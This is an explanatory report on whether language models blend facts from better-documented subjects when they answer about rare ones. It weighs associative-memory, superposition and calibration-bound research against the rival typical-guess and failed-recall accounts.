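# Whether language models blend facts from other subjects when asked about rare ones

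## What the claim says, and how models do on rare subjects

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The public asks these models about people, places, books and products. The answers read equally well whether or not they are right, but they tend to be wrong more often when the training text barely mentions the subject.

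One explanation of those errors is the blending account: the false details in an answer about a little-known person or place come from better-documented people or places that resemble it. Asked about an obscure botanist, a model would attach to her name the university of one famous botanist and the birthplace of another. The account has two main rivals. On the typical-guess account, false details are simply what is common for subjects of that kind and have no particular source. On the failed-recall account, the model stored the right fact but did not retrieve it. ("Subject" here means whatever a question is about, and a rare subject is one that the training text mentions only a few times.)

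### How a model comes to hold facts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters to make that word slightly more probable. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no statement in the training text is labeled true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language. It learns about Napoleon's birthplace, for example, because doing so improves its predictions of sentences about Napoleon.

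Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process in a small model trained on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. The researchers tested the model on sentence forms it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned overall frequencies, such as how common each birthplace was in the population, and did as well as an ideal predictor with no information about any individual. Its performance then plateaued for a period almost proportional to the number of people. It began to tie particular values to particular names only after this plateau.

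As the model gained this knowledge, it also began to make a new kind of error. For names absent from training, it stopped following the overall frequencies and put too much probability on particular wrong values, though it was less confident than it was about people it had learned. The experiment used a small network and artificial text, so the timings will not carry over to commercial models. It does show that the same training can produce both accurate recall and confident errors, even when the data contains no false sentences.

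A database, by contrast, keeps a row for Napoleon, with a field for his birthplace, and a search for someone who has no row returns nothing. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe ordinary language models as storing facts and patterns of language intertwined across billions of parameters. They built an alternative that looks up specific facts, such as Napoleon's birth date of 15 August 1769, in an external store of 54.6 million entries, and leaves only general knowledge to the network, such as that people have mothers and are born somewhere. Deleting an entry removes that fact from the system, whereas facts in an ordinary model are hard to remove and hard to trace to their source. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, list attribution, editing and removal as difficulties of storing facts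 this way. Attribution matters most here because the dispute is about where false details come from, and nobody can read a detail's origin directly from the model.

An ordinary model also has no built-in empty result to return. It computes a probability for every possible next word, whatever the question, and will produce some name or date unless training has made "I don't know" the likely continuation. This is usually called hallucination, which in this report means a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular systems for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, one with Harvard and 2005 attached and another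 with MIT and 2007. None had the right title or the right year, 2001. An answer like that contains several false details that can be checked separately, and the blending account is about individual details of this kind.

### How far accuracy falls

In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) measured how rarity affected an earlier generation of models. They took 7,919 names of people, products, places and other things from real conversations between users and chatbots, had 15 models write a paragraph about each, and checked the statements automatically against web pages. About half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, and the eight models compared on this point gave a lower share of error-free answers about them. Models without web search also did markedly worse as the names became rarer. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the statements that the automatic checker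 had rejected, roughly a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes.

The most detailed recent figures come from RiDiC, a collection of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models that Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) assembled for *The Chronicles of RIDIC*. They ranked subjects by views of their English Wikipedia pages in 2024 and cut each ranking into three tiers, each with a third of all views. Only 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with a page, make up the top tier. Two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote about every subject. A checking program split each answer into single statements and compared them with Wikipedia. The table gives the English results, as the percentage of statements that the subject's own page supported.

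| Model | Tier by page views | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | most viewed | 58 | 72 | 53 |
| | middle | 42 | 70 | 48 |
| | least viewed | 25 | 43 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | most viewed | 61 | 74 | 58 |
| | middle | 45 | 70 | 49 |
| | least viewed | 27 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | most viewed | 74 | 88 | 77 |
| | middle | 63 | 85 | 72 |
| | least viewed | 50 | 63 | 63 |

The order is the same in all nine comparisons. The models' answers about rare subjects were nearly as detailed as those about popular ones, but contained more unsupported material. Llama's answers contained about 32 checkable statements for a most-viewed river and 30 for a least-viewed one, and GPT-5's contained 30 and 27.

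A statement rated "unsupported" isn't necessarily false, and pages on obscure rivers contain little information to check against. When Braslavski and colleagues let the checker consult more Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's gap between the top and bottom tiers shrank from 24 percentage points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. Missing evidence therefore probably caused some of the original gap. But the narrowing is also suspect, because much of it came from lower scores for the famous subjects. Extra evidence cannot make a supported statement unsupported, so the checker must have made mistakes when using the additional pages. A gap remains under both procedures.

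River lengths can be checked without judging whether a page supports a sentence. Measured against Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, Llama's average relative error rose from 7% for the most-viewed rivers to 63% for the least-viewed, and Qwen's rose from 3% to 80%. GPT-5's fell from 10% to 4% in the middle tier, then rose to 17% for the least-viewed. Little-known rivers are mostly shorter, which inflates relative error, but the typical error in kilometres also grew, from 51 to 99 for GPT-5. Wikidata has errors too. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, where Wikipedia had 156, and comparing a correct answer with one such entry would add almost 20 percentage points to the average relative error over 500 rivers.

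Page views are also only a stand-in for mentions in the training text, which the theory is about. RiDiC puts the 2024 Spanish floods in its middle tier, but Llama-3-8B can't have read about them, since Zhao, Goyal and colleagues say its knowledge ends in March 2023. RiDiC also leaves out the shortest Wikipedia pages because they give a checker too little to work with, so the rarest subjects are missing.

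Not every model shows the pattern, either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. DeepSeek V3.2's precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose from 37% for the least documented group to 48% for the best documented, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 43% and 46% across the groups. But Llama 4 Scout reproduced less than a tenth of the reference facts in every group, so it may be leaving out the details that other models get wrong. The fall in accuracy on rare subjects looks like a strong tendency whose size depends on the model and the method of checking.

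### One wrong biography, three explanations

Suppose that Geertje Hollema, an invented person, was a Dutch botanist who was born in Assen in 1884, studied at Groningen and worked for a seed company. A user asks a model about her, and the output describes a Dutch botanist who was born in Haarlem in 1879, studied at Leiden and worked at a botanical garden. Two of the six details are right, so a factuality test would score the answer at 33%.

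On the blending account, Haarlem came from one famous botanist and the garden from another. On the typical-guess account, the model filled the gaps with what is generally true of Dutch botanists of her time. On the failed-recall account, Groningen is stored in the parameters, and the model would have produced it if the prompt had been the opening of her encyclopedia entry. The score is 33% whichever account is correct. Each account also predicts a better score for a more famous botanist, because more text about her would outweigh the text about other botanists, replace the guesswork, or make the stored facts easier to recall. All three accounts predict the RiDiC figures, so the figures cannot favour any of them.

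Research suggests that models' wrong answers have more than one cause. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that Llama-3-8B answered 5% of questions correctly for the least popular subjects and 52% for the most popular. When they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name inside the network, some wrong answers shifted a great deal and others hardly at all, which suggests that the model goes wrong in at least two ways. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that accuracy alone gives little insight into the source of an error, since it counts a fact the model never stored the same as one it failed to retrieve.

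### Five claims in one

Testing the blending account requires examining the details themselves, and the account includes five separate claims about them. A "donor" is the other subject from which a false detail may have come.

1. Each false detail is true of some other real subject. If no botanist was born in Haarlem in 1879, that pair of details at least did not travel together from a single life.
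2. The donor resembles the subject of the question, for instance in profession, country, period or name.
3. The donor is better documented than the subject. Details borrowed just as often from equally obscure botanists would count against this.
4. One answer draws on several donors. If everything false about Hollema were true of one other woman, the model would have mistaken one person for another, which is a different fault from blending.
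5. Without the donor's text in training, the detail would change.

Any of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the rest. The first is easy to satisfy for some kinds of detail. More than 40,000 rivers have an English Wikipedia page, so almost any plausible wrong length will be the right length of some river, even if that river had no influence on the answer. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when a birthplace, a year and an employer all fit one person. The account also doesn't need every false detail to have a donor, as the word "each" implies. A fair test would measure the share of false details that have a donor and compare it with the share expected by coincidence.

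The fifth claim, which is about cause, separates blending from typical guessing most sharply. Suppose a famous botanist studied at Leiden. The first three claims would then hold for "Leiden" in Hollema's biography, but they would hold just as well if the model had produced Leiden because hundreds of botanists went there. Removing the famous botanist from the training text should change the answer if the model was blending, but not if it was guessing what is typical. Without the fourth claim, the account would still explain where errors come from, though "blending" would be the wrong name for it. Without the fifth, it would show only that a wrong answer resembles a fact about someone else.

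A looser wording of the account, that models stitch together facts from "unrelated sources", is ambiguous. It could mean that the documents are unrelated, with different authors and subjects and no mention of each other, or that their subjects are unlike each other, as a botanist is unlike a river. The account requires only that the documents be separate, and its second claim is that their subjects are alike. For example, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines biographies that mix up people who share a name. These biographies involve separate documents about people a reader could easily confuse. Finding that a donor is similar to the subject is therefore no objection to the account. An answer about Hollema filled with details from footballers' lives would be harder to explain.

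## The case for blending: facts held in shared weights

Every sentence in a language model's training text adjusts the same weights, and for each sentence about Geertje Hollema, the invented botanist, there may be thousands about famous Dutch botanists. Supporters of the blending account think this sharing causes the false details a model gives about her. In their view, a question about her puts the model into nearly the same internal state as a question about a famous colleague, so the model retrieves some of the colleague's facts, which training has stored more firmly, along with her own. According to *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), the attributes in a prompt activate associations that training has strongly reinforced, and these pull the internal state toward that of a more famous subject.

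The blending account explains why the errors are specific and plausible, since Leiden is a real university where botanists studied. It needs no separate mechanism for making things up, because the model retrieves facts in the usual way and some of them belong to other people. It also suggests why training doesn't remove the fault. Nearly all Dutch botanists speak Dutch, so borrowing facts about similar people gives the right answer about Hollema's language. A model that never borrowed would do worse on questions about traits that similar people share.

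### How a shared store leaks

The simplest mathematical version of this idea is the associative memory, a model of storage with a long history in neural computation. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, applied it to factual recall, and Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used it to explain how new facts damage old ones. For one kind of fact, such as where people studied, it works like this:

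1. Each subject has a key k, a list of numbers that encodes the subject inside the model. Researchers call such a list a vector, and the encoding a representation.
2. Each possible answer has an output vector u.
3. To store a fact, multiply every number in the answer's u by every number in the subject's k. The result is a square grid of products, written u kᵀ. The store W is the sum of the grids for all the facts: W = Σ u kᵀ.
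4. To answer a question, multiply W by the subject's key and compare the result with each answer's output vector. The score of an answer is uᵀWk, and the answer with the highest score wins.

The leak comes from the last step. Multiplying one stored grid by the key of the subject in question gives back that grid's u, scaled by the overlap between the two keys. If all keys have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the output vectors of different answers are also perpendicular, the score takes a simple form:

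score of answer y for subject x = sum of the overlaps between x and every stored subject whose answer is y

Suppose Hollema's key is (1, 0) and a famous colleague's is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A question about where Hollema studied then gives Groningen a score of 1, from her own fact, and Leiden a score of 0.6, from the colleague's. This is interference, a change in a model's output about one subject because of what it learned about another. If the colleague's key were (0, 1), the overlap would be 0 and the colleague's fact would add nothing to the scores.

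Perpendicular keys would prevent blending, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. A store with keys of 1,000 numbers would be full after 1,000 facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that with random keys, which overlap slightly, the number of facts that can be stored without error grows roughly with d², the number of parameters in the store. A model that must store many facts in limited space therefore benefits from letting keys overlap.

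The same theorem limits the blending account, because its overlapping keys cause no mistakes. Random overlaps are small and about as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The proof assumes that keys are random and that no two subjects share an answer. Without the second assumption, the capacity of this simple store can drop back to about d. Many real subjects share a university, employer or birthplace, and their keys are not random.

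In Kaplan and colleagues' formula for training, one step on a fact changes the score of any answer for any other subject by the product of two numbers. One number depends on the answers and the size of the step, and the other is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. By this formula, a stored fact is easier to lose when its answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best one. Facts about rare subjects would usually be in this position. But Kaplan and colleagues built the formula to explain why fine-tuning a model on new facts damages facts it already knew well, and they describe it as qualitative. It predicts which facts will be damaged most but not by how much, and it treats the whole network as a single grid.

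### From one donor to many

The basic formula gives every stored fact the same weight, so it doesn't account for rarity. We can include rarity by assuming that each fact has a storage strength, which rises with the number of times the model has trained on it. A neighbour then contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with the subject being asked about. The numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

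| Answer | Where the score comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Groningen (correct) | Hollema's own fact: strength 0.2, overlap 1 | 0.2 |
| Leiden | One famous botanist: strength 1, overlap 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utrecht | Three famous botanists: strength 1, overlap 0.3 each | 0.9 |

If the store held only the first two rows, the model would answer "Leiden", because Leiden scores higher than Groningen. The botanist from Leiden fits the description of a donor because the detail is true of her, she resembles Hollema, and she is better documented. If the model had trained on no text about her, Leiden's score would fall to zero and the answer would change to Groningen. Adding the three Utrecht botanists to those two rows changes the answer from Leiden to Utrecht, although each of them resembles Hollema less than the botanist from Leiden does.

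Now the donor is harder to identify. Utrecht would still win with a score of 0.6 if one of the three subjects were removed. Removing two would lower its score to 0.3, and the answer would go back to Leiden. An experimenter who removed one subject at a time would therefore see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that Utrecht had no donor, even though all three subjects contributed to the error.

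The number of contributors can keep growing. Suppose the keys of all Dutch botanists share a common part, so that each overlaps with Hollema's by 0.3. The store holds 40 well-documented Dutch botanists who studied at Leiden and 25 who studied at Utrecht. Leiden scores 40 × 0.3 = 12 and Utrecht scores 25 × 0.3 = 7.5. The ranking now depends only on how many botanists studied at each place, as the typical-guess account predicts. Removing one Leiden graduate lowers Leiden's score from 12 to 11.7.

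The two accounts are therefore ends of one scale, at least in this model. The scale measures the share of the winning score that comes from the largest contributor, which was all of it when one botanist supplied Leiden, a third when three supplied Utrecht, and a fortieth in the last case. "Blending" is a useful description when a few subjects supply most of the score. When dozens contribute equally, "typical guess" is a simpler description of the same thing. Supporters of blending have to show that a few subjects supply most of the score in real errors, and they can't do that from the formula alone.

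A network can also reduce the leak. The feed-forward layers of a language model, which process each word position separately, apply a nonlinear step between two grids. Nichani and colleagues showed that such a layer can approximate a store in which each overlap is raised to a power, so that small overlaps shrink much faster than large ones. With overlaps squared, the illustration still gives the wrong answer: Groningen scores 0.2, Leiden 0.25 and Utrecht 0.27. With overlaps cubed, it gives the right answer, because Leiden falls to 0.125 and Utrecht to 0.081 while Groningen stays at 0.2. The same facts, with the same overlaps and strengths, can therefore produce a false detail or a true one depending on how sharply the network separates similar keys. Nobody has measured this separation for facts about rare people in a deployed model.

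### Why keys overlap at all

The argument so far assumes that representations overlap. The usual reason for expecting this is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is a botanist" or "is in the Netherlands", that the network represents by a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list.

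In one demonstration, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so when one feature is present, its two neighbours also register faintly. This interference is tolerable because the features rarely occur together and because a nonlinear step filters out some of the faint signals.

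The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network can in principle hold far more features than it has dimensions. The drawback is that the features overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tabulates how much each feature overlaps with every other, and the overlaps between different features are close to zero under light compression but substantial under heavy compression. Some features may also get no direction at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a range in which small networks represent some features with overlap and leave others out entirely. If a model had left out a subject in this way, it would have no fact about that subject to set against those about neighbouring subjects.

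Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) address rarity more directly in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They gave the features in a toy network unequal frequencies, as words have in real text. Frequent features tended to get longer vectors with small overlaps, while the more weakly represented features had large overlaps. If subjects behave like features, a rare subject has both disadvantages from the illustration, a weak fact of its own and close neighbours. They also analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. The squared overlaps are inversely proportional to the network's width (the number of dimensions in its vectors), so bigger models should suffer less interference. They wanted to explain why larger models predict text better, and didn't examine facts about people or places.

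Crowding, however, forces only small overlaps between vectors. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how small the largest overlap can be among a given number of vectors in a given number of dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015 for 50,000 vectors and about 0.016 for millions. A trained network may not reach the minimum, but overlaps of 0.3 or 0.5 are 20 to 30 times larger than lack of space requires. Overlaps that large would have to come from shared content. For example, the keys for two Dutch botanists overlap because both contain the directions for "Dutch" and "botanist".

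That supports the second claim of the blending account, that donors resemble the subject. It also means that superposition contributes less to the argument than its supporters sometimes suggest. Crowding alone would cause interference between whatever features happened to lie close together, and Elhage and colleagues present superposition as one explanation of why single neurons respond to *unrelated* things. Facts about a footballer could enter a botanist's biography that way as easily as facts about another botanist. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

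*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) examines knowledge editing in actual language models, where researchers alter a model's parameters to change one stored fact. It reports that facts overlap in several model families, so repeated edits eventually damage other facts. The overlap appeared only after whitening, a mathematical rescaling that removes the general correlations among a model's internal values. This complicates any test of the blending account, because the cosine between two subjects' raw representations may not determine how much one leaks into the other. The finding also concerns deliberate edits, which change a model much more abruptly than ordinary training does.

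### Answers as sums

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured how much each component of a language model contributed to the right answer and to wrong ones. They mainly used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and gave it short prompts such as the opening of a sentence on which country the Colosseum is in. They could separate the contributions because each component adds something to the score of every possible next word, and the total score is approximately the sum of these additions.

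They found four kinds of contribution. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, read mainly from the subject. Given "Colosseum", they raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation, the part of the prompt that specifies the kind of fact, and raise the scores of many countries at once. A third group of heads does both. The feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. Most of these contributions are too weak or too unspecific to determine the answer on their own, but they all raise the score of "Italy", so it ends up with the highest total.

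The model's individual parts often raise the scores of wrong answers. One attention head that reads from the subject raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a model can tolerate such contributions because the final step exaggerates differences between scores and the right answer usually has a large lead.

For a rare subject the lead would be small, and supporters of blending can argue that the stray contributions would then decide the answer. But if the heads that read from the subject contribute little about Hollema, the remaining contributions come from the relation. These rank universities in much the same way for every subject, so the answer would be a typical guess. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, accuracy did not fall on average, which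 suggests that in this model those outputs do not depend on the subject. Early results suggested that this is less true of larger models. A fact about a particular other person could come only from the subject heads, if they returned a neighbour's university in place of Hollema's, and the experiment gives no example of this. When the subject heads contributed attributes that were wrong for the question, such as "basketball" for Jordan, those attributes were still true of the subject.

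Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of hand-written prompts and kept only facts for which the model ranked the right answer among its ten most likely next words. Their results describe how successful recall works, but don't show whether the same parts of the model produce errors about people who rarely appear in its training data.

### Memories between memories

In the illustration, the stored facts compete and the memory returns one of them. Some associative memories can also return items that were never stored. These models represent memory as a landscape, with each stored item at the bottom of a valley. A question sets the starting point, the system's state moves downhill, and the answer is where it comes to rest. The bottom of a valley is called a minimum, and a minimum that matches no stored item is a false minimum.

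Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, designed a landscape in which every stored item keeps its own valley and additional valleys form where the originals overlap. In a one-dimensional example, two memories sit at 0 and 1.5, and each affects only points within a distance of 1, with a strength of 1 minus the square of the distance. At either memory the total strength is 1, because the other is too far away to contribute. Between 0.5 and 1 both contribute, and the total rises from 0.75 at the edges of that region to 0.875 at its centre, 0.75. A question that starts near the centre therefore ends at the halfway point, which is a third "memory" made from the other two.

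With images, this method produced pictures that were not in the stored set, which Hoover and colleagues present as a kind of creativity. The analogy with false biographies is appealing. A botanist blended from facts about two other people would be a stable result that the model reaches reliably, and the facts about each of those people would still be stored intact.

The more common form of dense associative memory, whose mathematics matches the attention step in a language model, returns a weighted average of the stored items. If one item is well separated from the rest, it gets nearly all the weight and the result is almost a perfect copy. If no item is well separated, the result is close to the average of everything in the store. Between these extremes, neighbouring items share one valley in the energy landscape instead of each having its own. The blend can again draw on few donors or many,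 though the mathematics of this model is quite different. The special landscape that Hoover and colleagues designed can keep every original and also create new memories, but ordinary language models have not adopted it.

Averages are also hard to reconcile with the claim that each false detail is true of someone else. If one botanist was born in 1871 and another in 1887, the average is 1879, the false birth year in Hollema's biography. A search for a donor born in 1879 would find nobody, or someone irrelevant, even though both botanists had caused the error. University names can't be averaged, so a network would have to produce one of them.

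It is uncertain whether language models have landscapes of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis in which Cherukuri and Varshney explain hallucination in terms of basins, or valleys, in a model's internal states, and say the structure of these basins depends on the task. To establish blending, researchers would also have to find a valley that questions about a rare subject lead into, and show that it lies between identifiable, better-documented subjects.

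### Fragments of text

*Mosaic Memory*, a 2024 experiment, is often taken as early evidence that models piece their output together. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, calls it foundational and describes models as patching together memories from similar or partly overlapping passages. The experiment tested something narrower than that description, which sounds very close to blending.

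In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wanted to help authors detect whether a developer had trained a model on their books. They hid artificial passages in books and later checked whether a model recognised them. Developers often delete repeated text before training, so the researchers tried near-copies. They inserted ten versions of a passage about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long into each of 100 public-domain books. They then trained an existing model of 1.3 billion parameters further on these books and measured how well its predictions distinguished the original passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

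| What each book contained | Recognition score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine near-copies, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| The original and nine near-copies, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

*Mosaic Memory* found that near-copies of a passage strengthened the model's memory of the original, even with about a third of the tokens changed. The associative memory account predicts this, since similar passages have overlapping keys and mostly continue in the same way, so their contributions add up. But the passages contained no facts about any subject, and the researchers measured recognition without asking the model to write anything. Blending also requires the opposite effect, in which similar subjects have different answers and the stronger answer displaces the weaker one. The paper is therefore evidence that similar passages reinforce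 one another in training, but not that a botanist's false birthplace came from another botanist.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, study fragments in the question. Their proposal is that parts of a prompt, which need not be next to each other, each pull in the content that accompanied them in training. They define the association between a fragment and a piece of output as the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the output is when the prompt contains the fragment, divided by how likely it is in general. If the fragments act independently, their associations add up:

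log probability of an output = sum of its associations with all fragments of the prompt + log of its overall probability

A hallucination occurs when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one. In one example, an open model called Olmo-7B was asked to complete the name of a successful singer, born in New York, whose name began with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been a correct answer, but the model named singers born elsewhere. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, and the word "never" did not cancel the association.

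Another example looks even more like borrowing from a better-known subject. Asked to summarise a research paper from its web address, OpenAI's GPT-4o instead described the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. Sun and colleagues then kept parts of the address and replaced the rest of the prompt, once with random tokens and once with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, and the Adam paper came up again each time. They note that other well-known papers from those years can appear in its place.

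They also tested the idea on a larger scale. For each hallucination, they searched for the fragment half the length of the prompt that was most strongly associated with it. They then replaced the rest of the prompt in several ways and counted how often the same false output returned. On average, it returned 46.5% of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. For biographies, the most relevant kind of text here, the rates were 29% and 17%, so the false detail did not return in most trials. Fragments chosen by other methods brought the false output back in no more than 5% of biographies, so something specific in the prompt does contribute to many of these errors.

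Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could search it for the source of the errors. They counted how often documents that contained a fragment also contained the false output. The more often they did, the more reliably the fragment tended to reproduce the error, with a correlation of 0.72. This comes closer than any other evidence for blending so far to connecting a model's errors with particular training documents. But it is still a correlation, because nobody removed the documents and retrained the model. A document that contains both the fragment and the false detail also need not be about a single, similar subject.

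The framework also gives too little support to the case for blending on rare subjects. Sun and colleagues distinguish errors in which a wrong association is much stronger than the right one from errors in which the two are about equal. The first group includes overshadowing, where a common part of a question determines the answer and the model ignores a rarer part. They place little-documented subjects mainly in the second group, where no fragment has a strong association with any answer and chance in the choice of words decides the outcome. Elsewhere they say that models rely on common but wrong associations and neglect rare but valid ones, which fits blending better, so their position is not entirely settled. But in their formula, when every association is close to zero, the sum vanishes and only the overall probability of each answer remains.

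## The case for typical guesses

When a prompt has no strong association with any answer, Sun and colleagues' formula depends only on how common each answer is overall. On the typical-guess account, models then rely on these overall frequencies. For example, a model may have stored nothing about where Geertje Hollema studied and still answer from what it has learned about which universities Dutch botanists usually attend.

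Pretraining rewards typical guesses. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that 40% of Dutch botanists studied at Leiden, 25% at Utrecht, 20% at Groningen and 15% at Amsterdam. If the model has to predict where a Dutch botanist studied and knows nothing else about them, its expected penalty is lowest when the probabilities it gives the four universities match those percentages.

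| Prediction | Leiden | Utrecht | Groningen | Amsterdam | Average penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real shares | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 1.90 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 |
| Near-certainty about Leiden | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.00 |

Without information about the individual, a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving each answer a probability equal to its real share. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies reached this penalty early and stayed there throughout its plateau, so a real network passes through a stage of pure typical guessing.

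### How often a calibrated model must err

A model that predicts text well can still write false sentences. Kalai and Vempala (2024) illustrate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with an invented sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write false ones.

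Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, they compare g, the probability that the model produces each possible statement, with p, the probability that the statement appears in fresh text from the same source as the training data. The model is calibrated if, among all statements with the same g, the average p equals g.

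If three statements make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the fresh text, a model that produces them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time is calibrated, because 40% is the average of 50% and 30%. A model that produces every possible statement equally often is also calibrated, so calibration is a low standard. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between each statement's g and the average p of its group.

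The theorem also uses the share of training sentences that state a fact found nowhere else in training. Suppose ten training sentences state birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give those of two obscure people, one each. The share is two out of ten, or 20%. It estimates how much of the fresh text will state facts that were missing from training. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other nine states the same fact, in which case a model trained on those nine would not have seen it.

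If 20% of the fresh text states new facts, a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. Among these, false statements far outnumber true ones, and Kalai and Vempala assume that nothing in the training text helps to tell them apart. Nearly all of the 20% will therefore be false. In full, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 6.2 ÷ √n

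Here n is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact. The ratio compares the numbers of possible true and false statements of this kind. With a million documents, a share of 20%, miscalibration of 0.03 and 100,000 false statements for every true one, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.003 − 0.006, or about 16%.

A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. A model that only repeats facts from its training text never makes a false statement. But all of its output is facts that make up only 80% of the fresh text, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2 and the bound falls to zero.

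The bound covers less than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear several times in training. One example is references to published articles, since most articles appear on several web pages. They suggest that models may invent references because of limited capacity instead. The bound also leaves out many facts about rare subjects. The length of a little-known river may appear on several pages, and unless the developers removed all but one as duplicates, the bound doesn't explain why a model gets the length wrong.

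It also depends on an assumption that fits neither account well. In the simplest version, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so no university is more typical of Dutch botanists than another, and a similar botanist's university is no better a guess than any other. A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but this makes the third term larger. If the most likely statement is ten times as probable as the average one, the minimum in the example drops from 16% to 13%. Kalai and Vempala note that predictable behaviour, such as eating the same lunch every day, could lower the hallucination rate, because a model can learn the pattern.

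### Birthdays and the extension to questions

The 2024 theorem covers text that a model writes without a prompt. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They start from the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Any language model can do this task if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a model writes false statements at a rate at least about twice its rate of misjudgements on an even mix of true and false statements, less two correction terms. For facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of people missing from the training text, the model judges little better than chance. Its misjudgement rate is then near 50%, which means that nearly everything it writes about those birthdays is false.

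The extension makes the bound useful for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term of the older formula is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, which is too large for the bound to be useful at 99% confidence. The corresponding term in the newer formula is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.0055. If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them state a birthday that appears nowhere else, the minimum error rate is about 18% before subtracting miscalibration.

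This version assumes that the right answers are random and independent. That is reasonable for birthdays, since knowing one botanist's date doesn't help with another's, but unreasonable for universities. Birthdays are therefore a good place to look for pure guessing. An open model gave three wrong dates for Kalai's own birthday, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which look like draws from a wide spread. One dominant donor would probably have led to the same date each time, although several weak donors could have produced different ones.

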